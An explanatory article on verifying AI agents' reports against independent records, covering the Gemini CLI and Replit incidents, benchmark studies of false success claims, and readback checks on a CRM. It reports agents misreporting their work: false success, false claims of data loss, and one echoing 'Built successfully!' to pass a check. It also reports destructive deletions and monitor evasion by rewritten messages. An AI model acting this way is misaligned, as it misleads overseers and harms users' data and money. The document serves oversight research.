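# Checking what AI agents did against independent records

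## Why an agent's report needs an independent check

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or run commands on a computer. Companies use agents to update customer records, issue refunds and repair servers. When an agent finishes a task, it normally writes a short report, and whoever set the task tends to rely on it. But the model generates the report from the information it received during the task, so it may report that it issued a refund without having checked that the payment system recorded one. Checking the report means reading a record that another system keeps, such as a row in a database or the current state of the repaired server.

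### The Gemini CLI incident

In a much-discussed case from July 2025, Anuraag Gupta tried out Gemini CLI, Google's recently launched command-line coding agent, on a folder of coding experiments on his Windows desktop. Gupta is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and, according to Slashdot, made clear that he is not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, and then a series of `move` commands. Vanlightly, who read the session transcript, reports in *Remediation* that the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files in it and declared this stage of the work complete.

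Gupta could not find the new folder, so he asked the agent to undo the operation. It searched but failed, and its final message included the words "I have lost your data."

In Gupta's explanation, reported in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), `mkdir` had failed and the agent had not detected the failure. He argued that on Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file. Each move would then have given another file the same name and overwritten the previous one, until only the last file remained.

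Parts of this account are doubtful. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on frontpage, programmers objected that Windows stops with an error when asked to move several files to a single file name, and that a chain of overwrites should have left one last file on the desktop. A later comment quotes a follow-up that Gupta posted to his bug report, in which he said he had found the files in the root of his C: drive after a deeper search and apologised for the alarm. If this second-hand quotation is accurate, the agent destroyed nothing and was wrong twice in one session, first in reporting that the move had worked and then in reporting that the data was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* nevertheless describes the files as permanently deleted.

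Listing the new folder by its full desktop path straight after `mkdir` would have stopped the sequence under either version of events. WinBuzzer gives a similar diagnosis, that the agent never made a "read-after-write" check. The full path matters because the agent had used a relative path, `..\anuraag_xyz project`, which points to a folder one level up from wherever the command runs. One commenter guessed that `mkdir` had worked but that this path did not point to the desktop, which would fit with the files turning up elsewhere. If so, a listing through the same relative path would have found the folder and seemed to confirm that it was on the desktop.

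### Claim, tool response and effect

An agent's claim, the tool response and the effect are easy to confuse. The *claim* is what the agent says it did, in prose or in a status field it fills in itself. The *tool response* is what the tool returned to the agent, such as "200 OK" (the standard web code for a successful request) or a timeout. The *effect* is the actual change in the outside system.

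Suppose a shop owes a customer £80 and its agent calls a payment company's refund tool. We can treat three things as yes or no: whether the agent claims a refund, whether the tool's response indicates one, and whether the money moved. If the three answers don't all match, one differs from the other two. Any of the three can be the one that differs, and it can be either a yes or a no, so a single refund can produce six different mismatches.

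| Odd one out | Claim | Tool response | Effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | yes | no | no | The tool returned "amount exceeds limit"; the agent told the customer that the refund was on its way |
| Claim | no | yes | yes | The tool confirmed the refund; the agent misread a long response and apologised for failing |
| Effect | yes | yes | no | The tool returned "200 OK" on accepting the request; the bank rejected the payment an hour later |
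| Effect | no | no | yes | The connection timed out after the money had moved; the agent reported a failure |
| Tool response | yes | no | yes | The connection timed out after the money had moved; the agent claimed success anyway |
| Tool response | no | yes | no | The tool accepted a request that the bank later rejected; the agent misread the response and reported a failure |

If the agent's claim is wrong but the tool response matches the actual effect, a careful reader of the transcript can catch the error because the tool response contradicts the claim. If the tool response is wrong and the agent's claim is right by luck, the reader will see a contradiction but wrongly believe the tool response. The error is hard to catch when the claim and the tool response agree but the actual effect is different, because the transcript is consistent. Only checking the payment system will reveal it.

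If we set the tool response aside, comparing the agent's claim with the effect gives four outcomes. In a *true success*, the agent says it did the task, and it did. In an *honest failure*, the agent did not do the task and says so, which is useful because a person can take over. In a *false success*, the agent says it did the task, but the outside system shows that it didn't. False success is usually the most troublesome of the four because nobody checks the task again until the customer complains. How often it happens varies a good deal with the task.

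In the fourth outcome, the task succeeds but the agent does not detect it. One commenter on frontpage said that Claude, Anthropic's model, often missed the terminal output of tests that had passed, treated its code as wrong, and tried one simpler approach after another until it could read the output. Retrying like this wastes time when the task is coding, but an agent that retries a successful refund can pay the customer twice.

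An agent's claims of failure need checking as much as its claims of success. Days before the Gemini session, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database. Vanlightly recounts that the agent also told him a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

### The postcondition

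To call a claim true or false, one needs a statement that the outside system can settle. Write S for the state of that system before the agent acts and S′ for its state afterwards. A *postcondition* is a predicate C(S′), a yes-or-no statement about the state after the action that must hold if the agent did the task. For the refund it might run:

C(S′) = the payment system contains exactly one refund for this order, its amount is £80.00, and its status is "settled".

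The predicate checks the final state, not the agent's tool calls or anything the agent wrote. The agent can reach the right state by any route, but a series of calls that looks flawless still fails if it leaves the wrong state. The predicate's exact wording also matters, because a double payment would pass if "exactly one" were replaced with "at least one".

Checking some tasks requires information from before the agent acted. For example, S′ alone is not enough to check that every file from the old folder is now in the new one, because S′ doesn't include a list of what used to be in the old folder. The fix is to save that list before the agent starts and treat it as a fixed part of C.

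It is also easy to choose a check that is too weak. After its moves, Gemini CLI listed the old folder, found no files, and took this as proof that the moves had succeeded. But the old folder would also contain no files if they had been deleted or moved to the wrong place. To confirm that the moves had succeeded, the agent had to look at the destination.

A long task can have a postcondition for each step as well as one for the whole. For `mkdir`, the postcondition is that the folder exists at the given path. Checking this right after `mkdir` runs takes one command and comes before the moves, which are much harder to undo.

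### The readback and its three verdicts

The *truth source* is the record or measurement against which someone checks the claim. A *readback* is a read of the truth source after the action, compared with the postcondition. It has three possible verdicts:

- **Holds:** the read succeeded and C(S′) is true.
- **Does not hold:** the read succeeded and C(S′) is false.
- **Unknown:** the read did not yield enough to decide, because it timed out, say, or the checker lacked permission.

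A program that allows only "holds" and "does not hold" has to record a failed read as one of them. If it records "holds", it may accept a false report of success. If it records "does not hold", the agent may repeat a refund that had already gone out. *Critical Workspace Sync Failure*, a user's bug report on Google's AI developer forum, describes a worse result. By the user's account, which nobody appears to have confirmed, a code editor treated any failed read of a file as a deletion and broadcast that deletion when it synchronised the workspace. The user's first requested fix was to make the editor distinguish a missing file from a read that had timed out or failed because the file system was busy.

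Gemini CLI made the same mistake in its written confession. It said that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and two sentences later it said that it had lost the data. Given that constraint, it could only conclude that it didn't know whether the data was lost. If Gupta's follow-up is right, the files were somewhere the agent could not search.

A postcondition with several parts is false if any part is false, unknown if no part is false but at least one is unknown, and true only if every part is true. For example, if a refund record shows the wrong amount, the postcondition is false even if the checker could not read the record's status. If the amount is right but the status is unreadable, the result is unknown. An unknown result calls for another read a little later or review by a person, and does not justify repeating the action.

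A readback must also do nothing except read. Suppose a checker tests for the new folder by running `mkdir` a second time. The command returns an error if the folder exists and creates it if it doesn't, so every later check will pass regardless of what the first command did. A check that repairs problems without reporting them has the same defect, because it hides the original failure and reports on a state it produced itself. A checker can also repeat reads freely, as an "unknown" verdict requires. The simplest safeguard is to give the checker read-only credentials.

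Whether to attempt a repair is a separate decision, and perhaps one for someone else. After reading the Gemini transcript, Vanlightly was not sure he would want such an agent to attempt a repair, because its picture of the folders no longer matched the real ones and further commands might do more damage.

### Asking the agent again

An easier option is to ask the model "did it work?". Many users do this, and it sometimes helps. One commenter on frontpage posted part of a session in which Claude set out to remove an unused function, deleted the whole source file instead, noticed the error without prompting and restored the file. The model already had the evidence, so a second look was enough to find the mistake.

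When the evidence is not there, a second look cannot supply it. Take the refund tool that returns "200 OK" on accepting a request, whatever the bank does later. Call the two possible end states S′₁ (the bank paid) and S′₂ (the bank refused). The model's input is identical in both, and so

P(answer "yes" | S′₁) = P(answer "yes" | S′₂).

The answer therefore doesn't show which state is real. The same is true of an answer from a more capable model, or from a second model that reads the same transcript. Either model might account for how often such payments fail and answer more cautiously, but it would be equally cautious in both states. A readback, meaning a fresh read of the payment system, would help.

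Asking the agent again can also make matters worse, because the model may give an explanation it has no grounds for. When Gemini CLI reviewed its own commands, it concluded that `mkdir` had probably failed silently and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. Gupta's published analysis, which he said he wrote with the help of AI, gave much the same account, and the press repeated it. In the follow-up quoted on frontpage, he said the agent's responses and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". Several rounds of reasoning about the transcript had produced a detailed but apparently false history, which a search of the disk corrected.

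### Independence

A readback is only as good as its *independence*, the degree to which the acting system can change the result only by producing the effect. Another frontpage commenter described a coding agent that could not get a program to build, so it ran `echo`, a command that prints whatever text it is given, with the words "Built successfully!". A checker that scanned the terminal for that phrase would have passed the build. For every truth source, it matters who can write the record and how. For a customer's details, the truth source is the row in the customer database. For a message, it may be the entry in a queue of outgoing work, or the processing status, which shows whether anything has since acted on that entry. For a repaired server, it is a health probe, a test request to the running service. For a payment, it may be a receipt signed by another party. An agent with write access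 to the shop's database can set a row to "refunded" without moving any money, but it cannot produce the payment company's signature without the company's key.

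## Customer-service agents compared with the database

Counting how often agents report work they have not done requires many runs and, for each run, a record of what happened that the agent's prose cannot alter. Benchmarks provide both, because the outside system is a simulation that a scoring program can inspect after the agent finishes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 published runs by eight language models on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs, and Advani classed 616 of the failures as false successes.

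### How tau2-bench scores a run

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates an airline, a retailer and a phone company. In each run, the agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, while a second language model plays the customer. The retailer's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has six tools that read it and seven that change it.

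For airline and retail tasks, a program compares the final database with the state the task calls for. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run in these two domains passes only if the agent has also told the customer everything the task requires, such as the flight times. Telecom tasks use a list of assertions about the final state, for example that the customer's phone service is "connected". Each assertion is a postcondition, written as C(S′) above.

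The scoring works because the task writer specified in advance what the database should contain after the conversation. A real shop has a database but no such specification for each conversation, so it would have to write its own.

### Sorting the failures by what the agent claimed

The score shows that a run failed, but not what the agent told the customer, so Advani checked the agent's last message against two sets of text patterns. The first set matched phrases of completion, such as "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" or "refund of $". The second matched admissions, such as "I cannot", handovers, such as "transferring you to a human", and questions that leave the task open, such as "shall I proceed". Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message matched only the first set, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise.

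Human readers labelled 200 of the failures, 100 from each of the two clear groups, and agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed with the human readers in 83.5% of cases.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
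| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

These percentages are shares of the failed runs, and most runs did not fail. False success occurred in about 6% of all runs, about 10% of airline and retail runs, and 0.4% of telecom runs.

The share also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani read its reasoning and found that, instead of checking the state, it argued that the action should have worked and then reported success.

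### What the label counts

Advani's label applies when an agent has a failed score and a confident last message. Neither criterion tests whether what the agent wrote was true, so some of the 616 agents may have described their own actions accurately.

Suppose the agent violates the policy by cancelling an order, then tells the customer "your order has been cancelled". The message matches the database row, but the run fails because the order should not have been cancelled. This is a false success in the sense that matters to the company, so a readback should test the postcondition of the task and not just look for the change that the agent described.

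Other cases are less clearly the agent's fault. An airline or retail agent can leave the database exactly right and still fail because it didn't mention a required detail. The simulated customer can also ask for the wrong thing. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. An agent that carries out a mistaken request and reports doing so would count as a false success here. The published figures don't show how many of the 616 are like this, so 45% and 47% are rough estimates.

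### The same comparison in AppWorld

Advani repeated the exercise on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 750 tasks and scores each one by checking the final state of the database against hand-written assertions.

An agent's claim is easier to read on AppWorld than on tau2-bench because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field when it finishes, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Advani counted a false success whenever the field read "success" and the database check failed. Agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status (75.8%).

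This figure would be higher if Advani had not excluded two of the four agent designs, which are ways of organising the model's planning and tool calls. The published data cover 8,190 runs across all four designs. The two excluded designs, react and plan_exec, never wrote "fail" in any run, and Advani left them out because a field that always has the same value is not a self-assessment. That is reasonable for a study of how well agents judge themselves, but a company that relied on the field would still receive their claims of success, and every failed run in which they reported a status would be a false success.

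Advani also excluded runs that stopped midway without writing any status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 of these. If they all failed, which seems likely, false successes made up about 49% of the two designs' failures.

A user who sees "success" in the field wants to know how often it is wrong. Of the 2,014 "success" claims from the two designs that Advani kept, 1,425 (71%) were false. On tau2-bench the corresponding figure is at least 7%, and close to that if nearly every successful run ended with a claim of success. Much of the difference comes from how often the agents failed the tasks. The AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from before 2025, so their results should not be used as an estimate for current agents.

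False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, at 88.2% of failures, and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success made 23 tool calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the agents that wrongly claimed success had read data from an app but changed nothing.

### Why telecom looked different

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes. Advani suggests this is because the customer could see the outcome. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent has tools, but the telecom customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it. If the agent says that mobile data is back, the customer can check the phone and object.

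Advani states in places, as a finding, that false success falls by an order of magnitude when a second party can verify the state. Elsewhere the paper treats this as a hypothesis. The evidence supports only a hypothesis, because only one domain has such a second party, and that domain differs from the others in other ways besides the customer's phone.

Wording is one difference between the telecom and airline tasks. The completion phrases suit refunds and bookings, and a message such as "great, your data is working again" contains none of them, so it would be classed as ambiguous. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

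Retail and telecom are also scored differently. Telecom has no separate test of what the agent told the customer, so an agent cannot fail there merely by leaving out a detail. The simulated customers made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and 40% of retail ones. Both differences would inflate the retail count relative to telecom.

Even if the customer's phone does explain the gap, the agent might be more careful because somebody can contradict it, or it might learn from the customer that the phone still has no signal. If the information is what helps, showing the agent the result of a readback before it writes its report should work as well as involving a second party.

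Barres and colleagues' benchmark already allows a better test, because it has a mode without a customer in which the agent controls all the tools itself. Comparing false success on the same telecom tasks in both modes would hold the wording, scoring and type of problem constant.

### Language models as judges

A company that can't write a postcondition for every conversation might use a second language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 200 tau2-bench runs. Roughly half of the runs were true successes and half were false ones.

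Each judge labeled the task "completed" or "not completed" and gave its confidence c in that label, between 0 and 1. Advani converted this to a suspicion score s, equal to 1 − c for "completed" and c for "not completed". A "completed" label with 90% confidence therefore had a suspicion score of 0.1.

The measure of how well these scores work is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one false success and one true success at random. The AUROC is the probability that the false one has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting half:

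AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true).

A perfect judge scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means that the judge tends to rank the pair the wrong way round. No judge did better than 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score under every condition:

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.576 | 0.488 |
| The transcript without the closing message | 0.640 | 0.521 |
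| The transcript and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 | 0.494 |
| Only the customer's requests, tool calls and tool results | 0.605 | 0.545 |
| The transcript, with an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 |
| The transcript and the full task specification | 0.632 | 0.529 |

The last row is the most surprising. The specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could have checked the tool calls against that list. Providing the specification raised both scores a little compared with the transcript alone, but with only about 200 runs, a gain this small may be chance. In this benchmark the tool results come directly from the simulated database, so the judges had most of the evidence they needed and made poor use of it.

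Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence of success. To test this explanation, Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both are failures, so a judge that went by the outcome would find them equally suspicious and score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that in at least 70% of such pairs they were more suspicious of the agent that had admitted failing.

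But wording is probably not the full explanation. The scores stayed in this range when Advani removed the closing message, and even when the judge saw none of the agent's prose. Perhaps an agent that gives up also makes a different sequence of tool calls.

Advani reports that judges also did badly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this result is much weaker than it sounds. The test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no true successes. Since every run had failed, a perfect judge would have scored 0.5. The evidence against judges comes from the tau2-bench result, which covers five models from 2024 and 2025.

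### Cheap classifiers

Advani also trained some much simpler programs on the tau2-bench transcripts. The main one counts words and pairs of words, gives extra weight to those that appear in few transcripts (a method called TF-IDF), and passes the result to a standard classifier trained on labelled examples of true and false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

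In use, such a program would rank runs by suspicion and pass the top of the list to a human reviewer. With 10% of runs flagged, it caught 72% of the false successes (its *recall*), and 50% of the flagged runs were false successes (its *precision*). In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, about the proportion in the test data, the reviewer would read 100 transcripts, find 50 false successes and 50 false alarms, and miss the other 20 false successes. Flagging 20% of runs raised recall to 89% but lowered precision to 31%.

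The best judge caught 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, and Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many for the same reviewing effort. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs but only 7% of the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so it is a better basis for comparison, and the classifier still scores much higher, at 0.83 against 0.64.

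The 72% is probably too high for new kinds of task. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 when its training data included other runs of the same tasks, and 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. Joining up the three published pairs of recall and precision gives an AUROC of about 0.9, which is closer to the first figure.

The classifier also cannot be built without readbacks. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version recovered to 0.83 when given 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Those labels came partly from the database check. To use the method on its own conversations, a company would first have to compare a few hundred of them with its records.

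On AppWorld, Advani reports an even higher AUROC, 0.95, for a classifier that uses only the sequence of tool calls. It used the same 1,879 failed runs, so it predicts whether an agent that failed wrote "success" or "fail" in its status field, which a monitor can read directly. The AUROC therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would separate false successes from true ones.

Even a much better classifier could not replace a readback, because its only input is the transcript. It would give the same score whether or not the bank paid the refund. Asking the agent again whether the refund went through has the same limitation. A reviewer could use a score of 0.9 to decide which case to open first, but would still have to check the payment system before paying the customer again.

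It also lacks independence, because the agent writes much of the text that the classifier reads. In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures to confidently announce success. This made all 50 false successes by the study's own definition, but the classifier rated only 10 of them as more likely false than true.

### Newer models on robot tasks

More recent evidence comes from robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra on 30 tasks in a physics simulator, such as stacking blocks to match a drawing or setting up a chain of dominoes. The models received camera images and readings from the robot's joints. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or ran out of time, even if the robot had already reached the goal. A separate program then scored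 the outcome from the simulator's logs without telling the agent. *From Language to Action* (2026), a smaller robot study from earlier in the year, used much the same setup and judged outcomes by the simulator's final state.

Claude Code declared 82.1% of its failed episodes complete, and Codex declared 70.9% of its failed episodes complete. Of the episodes each agent declared complete, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's had failed. These models are far more capable than the ones in the AppWorld data and fail less often, but they still usually report success when they fail.

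Some of the reports described problems that the completion signal did not show. In one domino episode, Codex wrote that a blue domino "fell during handling" but still declared the task complete, so a program that read only the signal would have missed the problem.

Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images to GPT-6 Astra in a new session, with the instruction but without the agent's history. It classified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as failures, and more than 95% of the true completions as successes.

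This judge did far better than the ones on tau2-bench. It was a newer model, and it looked at pictures of the final state instead of a transcript of what the agent had done and said. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The result also covers only 23 of the 30 tasks, because Bai and colleagues left out one that neither agent solved and six, such as playing a tune, whose outcome is hard to see in a final image.

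Checking each step helped less. Bai and colleagues added automatic tests of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object, and reported any failure to the agent. The agent ended 81.2% of failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, down from 87.5%, and the success rate stayed at 73.3%. A robot can grasp and place every block successfully and still build the wrong house, so the final result also needs to be checked.

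### Figures from the laboratories

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting their own safety and capability tests. The closest figure to a false-success rate is the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement if the blog copied the numbers correctly. It does not contradict the 82.1% for Claude Code on robot tasks, because the rate is not a share of failed tasks and a summary can be dishonest without claiming that unfinished work is done.

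OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in its overview that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the total could have halved even if false completion claims stayed as common as before. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is a related fault, but it concerns answers to questions rather than actions in an outside system.

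## Reading back a CRM row

A CRM, or customer relationship management system, is the database where a company keeps records of its customers, deals and support cases. Colleagues and automatic rules keep changing rows in a live CRM while the agent works, so a readback has to allow for changes the agent didn't make. Such changes don't occur in tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the database.

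In an invented example, a sales manager writes to an agent, "Harlow Dental's renewal, deal D-4417, is now in Negotiation at £18,500. Please update it." The CRM lists the deal at £15,000 in the "Proposal" stage. It also lists a second deal, D-4471, with the same customer for equipment worth £62,000.

### The procedure

The postcondition should exist before the agent acts. Someone who writes it afterwards, with the agent's report and the changed row in view, can easily end up describing whatever the agent did. Here it might run:

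C(S′) is the condition that deal D-4417 has the amount £18,500.00 and the stage "Negotiation", and that its other fields and Harlow Dental's other deals are unchanged, with no deals added or missing.

"The same as before" needs some care, because a CRM often recalculates fields by itself. In this one, the stage determines the probability of winning the deal, and the expected value is the amount times that probability. The postcondition has to allow for both:

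| Field of D-4417 | Before | Required after |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £15,000 | £18,500 |
| Stage | Proposal | Negotiation |
| Win probability | 40% | 60% |
| Expected value | £6,000 | £11,100 |
| Owner | R. Patel | R. Patel |
| Version | 7 | 8 or higher |

The version is a number that the CRM increases by one whenever the row changes. If a CRM has no version numbers, a last-modified time serves much the same purpose.

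Next, the checker, a small program with read-only access to the CRM, saves a copy of both deals in a place the agent can't edit. The agent makes the update only after the checker has saved the copy.

The checker now fetches D-4417, the identifier in the manager's message. It doesn't take the identifier from the agent's report, because the agent may have edited the wrong deal. Suppose the agent swapped two digits, edited D-4471 and reported that D-4471 is now in Negotiation at £18,500. A checker that looks up D-4471 will find exactly those values and pass the update, even though it cut £43,500 from the wrong deal. If the manager had written only "the Harlow renewal", someone would have to settle which deal that means before the agent starts, so that the checker doesn't rely on the agent's guess.

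The checker compares every field in the postcondition, including those the agent didn't mention. It can ignore formatting, so that 18500 and 18,500.00 count as equal, but a looser test is risky. Checking only that the amount isn't empty, for example, would have passed the old £15,000. A tag such as "updated by agent" isn't evidence that the update was made if the agent writes the tag itself.

Then the checker compares the rest of the data with the saved copy. This is easy with two deals, but with a million rows the checker can instead query the CRM for rows that have changed since the copy was made. That query won't return deleted rows, so the checker also needs a row count or a deletion log. Colleagues' edits will set off false alarms. If the agent has its own account, the checker can avoid these by looking only at changes from that account, but it will then miss changes made by an automatic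 rule that the agent's update triggered.

Finally, the checker returns one of the three verdicts (holds, does not hold or unknown), along with the query it ran, the values it found, the row's version and the time of the read. A person can then see why the check failed without asking the agent.

### Five faults

Many checks do only part of this. An *existence check* asks whether the CRM contains D-4417. A *field check* compares the amount and stage of D-4417 with the required values. A *before-and-after comparison* looks for changes that the task did not call for, in that row or any other. Five faults show how they differ:

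| Fault | What happened | Existence check | Field check | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No row | The agent deleted D-4417 to re-enter it, and the re-entry failed | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Wrong row | The agent edited D-4471 | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Dropped field | The CRM saved the amount and ignored the stage | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Overwritten value | A rule moved the deal to "Pending approval" two seconds later | Misses | Catches, if it reads late enough | Misses |
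| Duplicate | The agent updated D-4417 and also created D-4502 with the same details | Misses | Misses | Catches |

Checking that the row exists is nearly useless for an update, because the row already existed before the update. The check is more helpful when the task is to create a row, but even then it can't detect a wrong amount.

Neither of the other checks is enough alone. An agent that does nothing passes the before-and-after comparison, since nothing changed that shouldn't have. The field check misses the duplicate because D-4417 itself is correct. For the wrong-row fault, it shows that D-4417 is still at £15,000, but not that the equipment deal has lost most of its value. Someone who corrected only D-4417 would leave the equipment deal with the wrong value.

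The overwritten value differs from the other faults because the agent may have done its job and reported it accurately. Suppose a company rule requires a manager's approval for any deal whose amount rises by more than 20%. The increase from £15,000 to £18,500 is 23%, so after the CRM saves the agent's update as version 8, the rule moves the stage to "Pending approval" in version 9. The verdict should still be "does not hold", because the deal is not in Negotiation, but setting the stage back to Negotiation would override the approval rule. The extra version suggests that something changed the row after the agent did, and the CRM's change history should show what.

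Duplicates often arise when an agent repeats a request after a timeout, but they can have more unusual causes. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the CRM company Salesforce, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, add 155 loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all four and told the customer about the points. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and other identifiers that the tools had not returned. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier result, and later repeated all four steps.

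The benchmark's checks on the agent's actions, their order and its reply all passed. Only the check on the loyalty balance failed, because the balance was 310 instead of 155. This field check caught the error because a balance adds up over transactions and the check tested for an exact figure. The benchmark also allows checks for a minimum number of entries, and a check for at least one transaction would have passed. No field of D-4417 adds up in this way, but a check on Harlow Dental's total would find £99,000 of deals instead of £80,500.

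### A small working tool

AgentSkeptic is a software package that compares an agent's tool calls with a database. The readme on Pkg Stats' *AgentSkeptic* page includes a demonstration with two workflows. In both, a log records that an agent called `crm.upsert_contact`, a tool that updates a contact or creates it if it doesn't exist. Following a rule for this tool in a separate file, the registry, the package uses a read-only query to find the row in the `contacts` table whose ID matches the one in the call, then compares the row's fields with those in the call.

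In the first workflow the row matches and the status is "complete". In the second there is no row, and the output includes these lines:

```
workflow_status: inconsistent
seq=0 tool=crm.upsert_contact
reference_code: ROW_ABSENT
```

The package can also summarise a run as TRUSTED, NOT TRUSTED or UNKNOWN, which correspond roughly to the three verdicts of a readback.

The readme warns that a match shows only that the database held the expected values at the time of the check, not that the tool ran or caused that state. A more serious limitation for the Harlow deal is that, in the demonstration, the ID and the expected field values both come from the agent's tool call. If the agent called the tool with D-4471, the package would look up D-4471, find £18,500 and report a match. It would therefore miss a write to the wrong row, though it would catch one that never arrived. A developer could avoid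 this by taking the expected values from the manager's message, since the package accepts them as ordinary data.

A missing row can also be a false alarm. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026), a blog post, describes an agent that had to check whether an event had happened. It searched a chat workspace, got no results and wrongly reported that the event had never happened. One of the agent's queries had put a person's display name in a field that expected an ID, and the search tool returned an empty list instead of an error.

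The checker can guard against this with a control query. The saved copy shows that D-4471 exists, so the checker can run the same query with D-4471 in place of D-4417. If that also returns nothing, the query is probably at fault and the verdict should be "unknown". The control has to use the same kind of filter as the original query. The agent in the blog post ran a control query to confirm that its search tool worked, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

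### Reading from a copy

A row can also appear to be missing or out of date because the checker has read an old copy. Large online services keep several copies of their data so that they can answer more requests and keep running if one machine fails. An update may reach one copy before the others. Until the others are updated, reading from them gives a *stale* result, such as D-4417 at £15,000 after the CRM has accepted the new amount.

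All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an essay on the storage systems behind Amazon's cloud, describes the possible guarantees about reading data after an update. Under *strong consistency*, every read after the update returns the new value. Under *eventual consistency*, every copy will return the new value at some point, provided that nobody changes it again first. The *inconsistency window* is the time between an update and the point when every reader is sure to see it. If nothing breaks, its maximum length depends on communication delays, the load on the system and the number of copies. If a backup database receives changes from the main database in batches, the window also depends on how often the batches go out.

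Whether a stale read is possible comes down to simple counting. Let N be the number of copies, W the number that must confirm an update before the system reports it complete, and R the number that each read consults. If

W + R > N,

every read consults at least one copy that has the update. With three copies, an update that has reached two of them and a read that consults two must have a copy in common. With a main database and one backup, N = 2. If the main database confirms an update by itself and the checker reads only from the backup, then W + R = 2, and the read can miss the update.

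Many systems offer a more limited guarantee called *read your own writes*, which means that a program that has updated a row will never afterwards read an older value of it. The guarantee usually lasts for one session, meaning one continuous connection. The program may still read a different value from the one it wrote, because an approval rule may have changed the row since.

This promise covers the agent that made the update. An independent checker has its own account and session, so the promise doesn't cover it and it is more likely to read stale data. Letting the agent read the row for the checker would solve that problem, but the check would no longer be independent.

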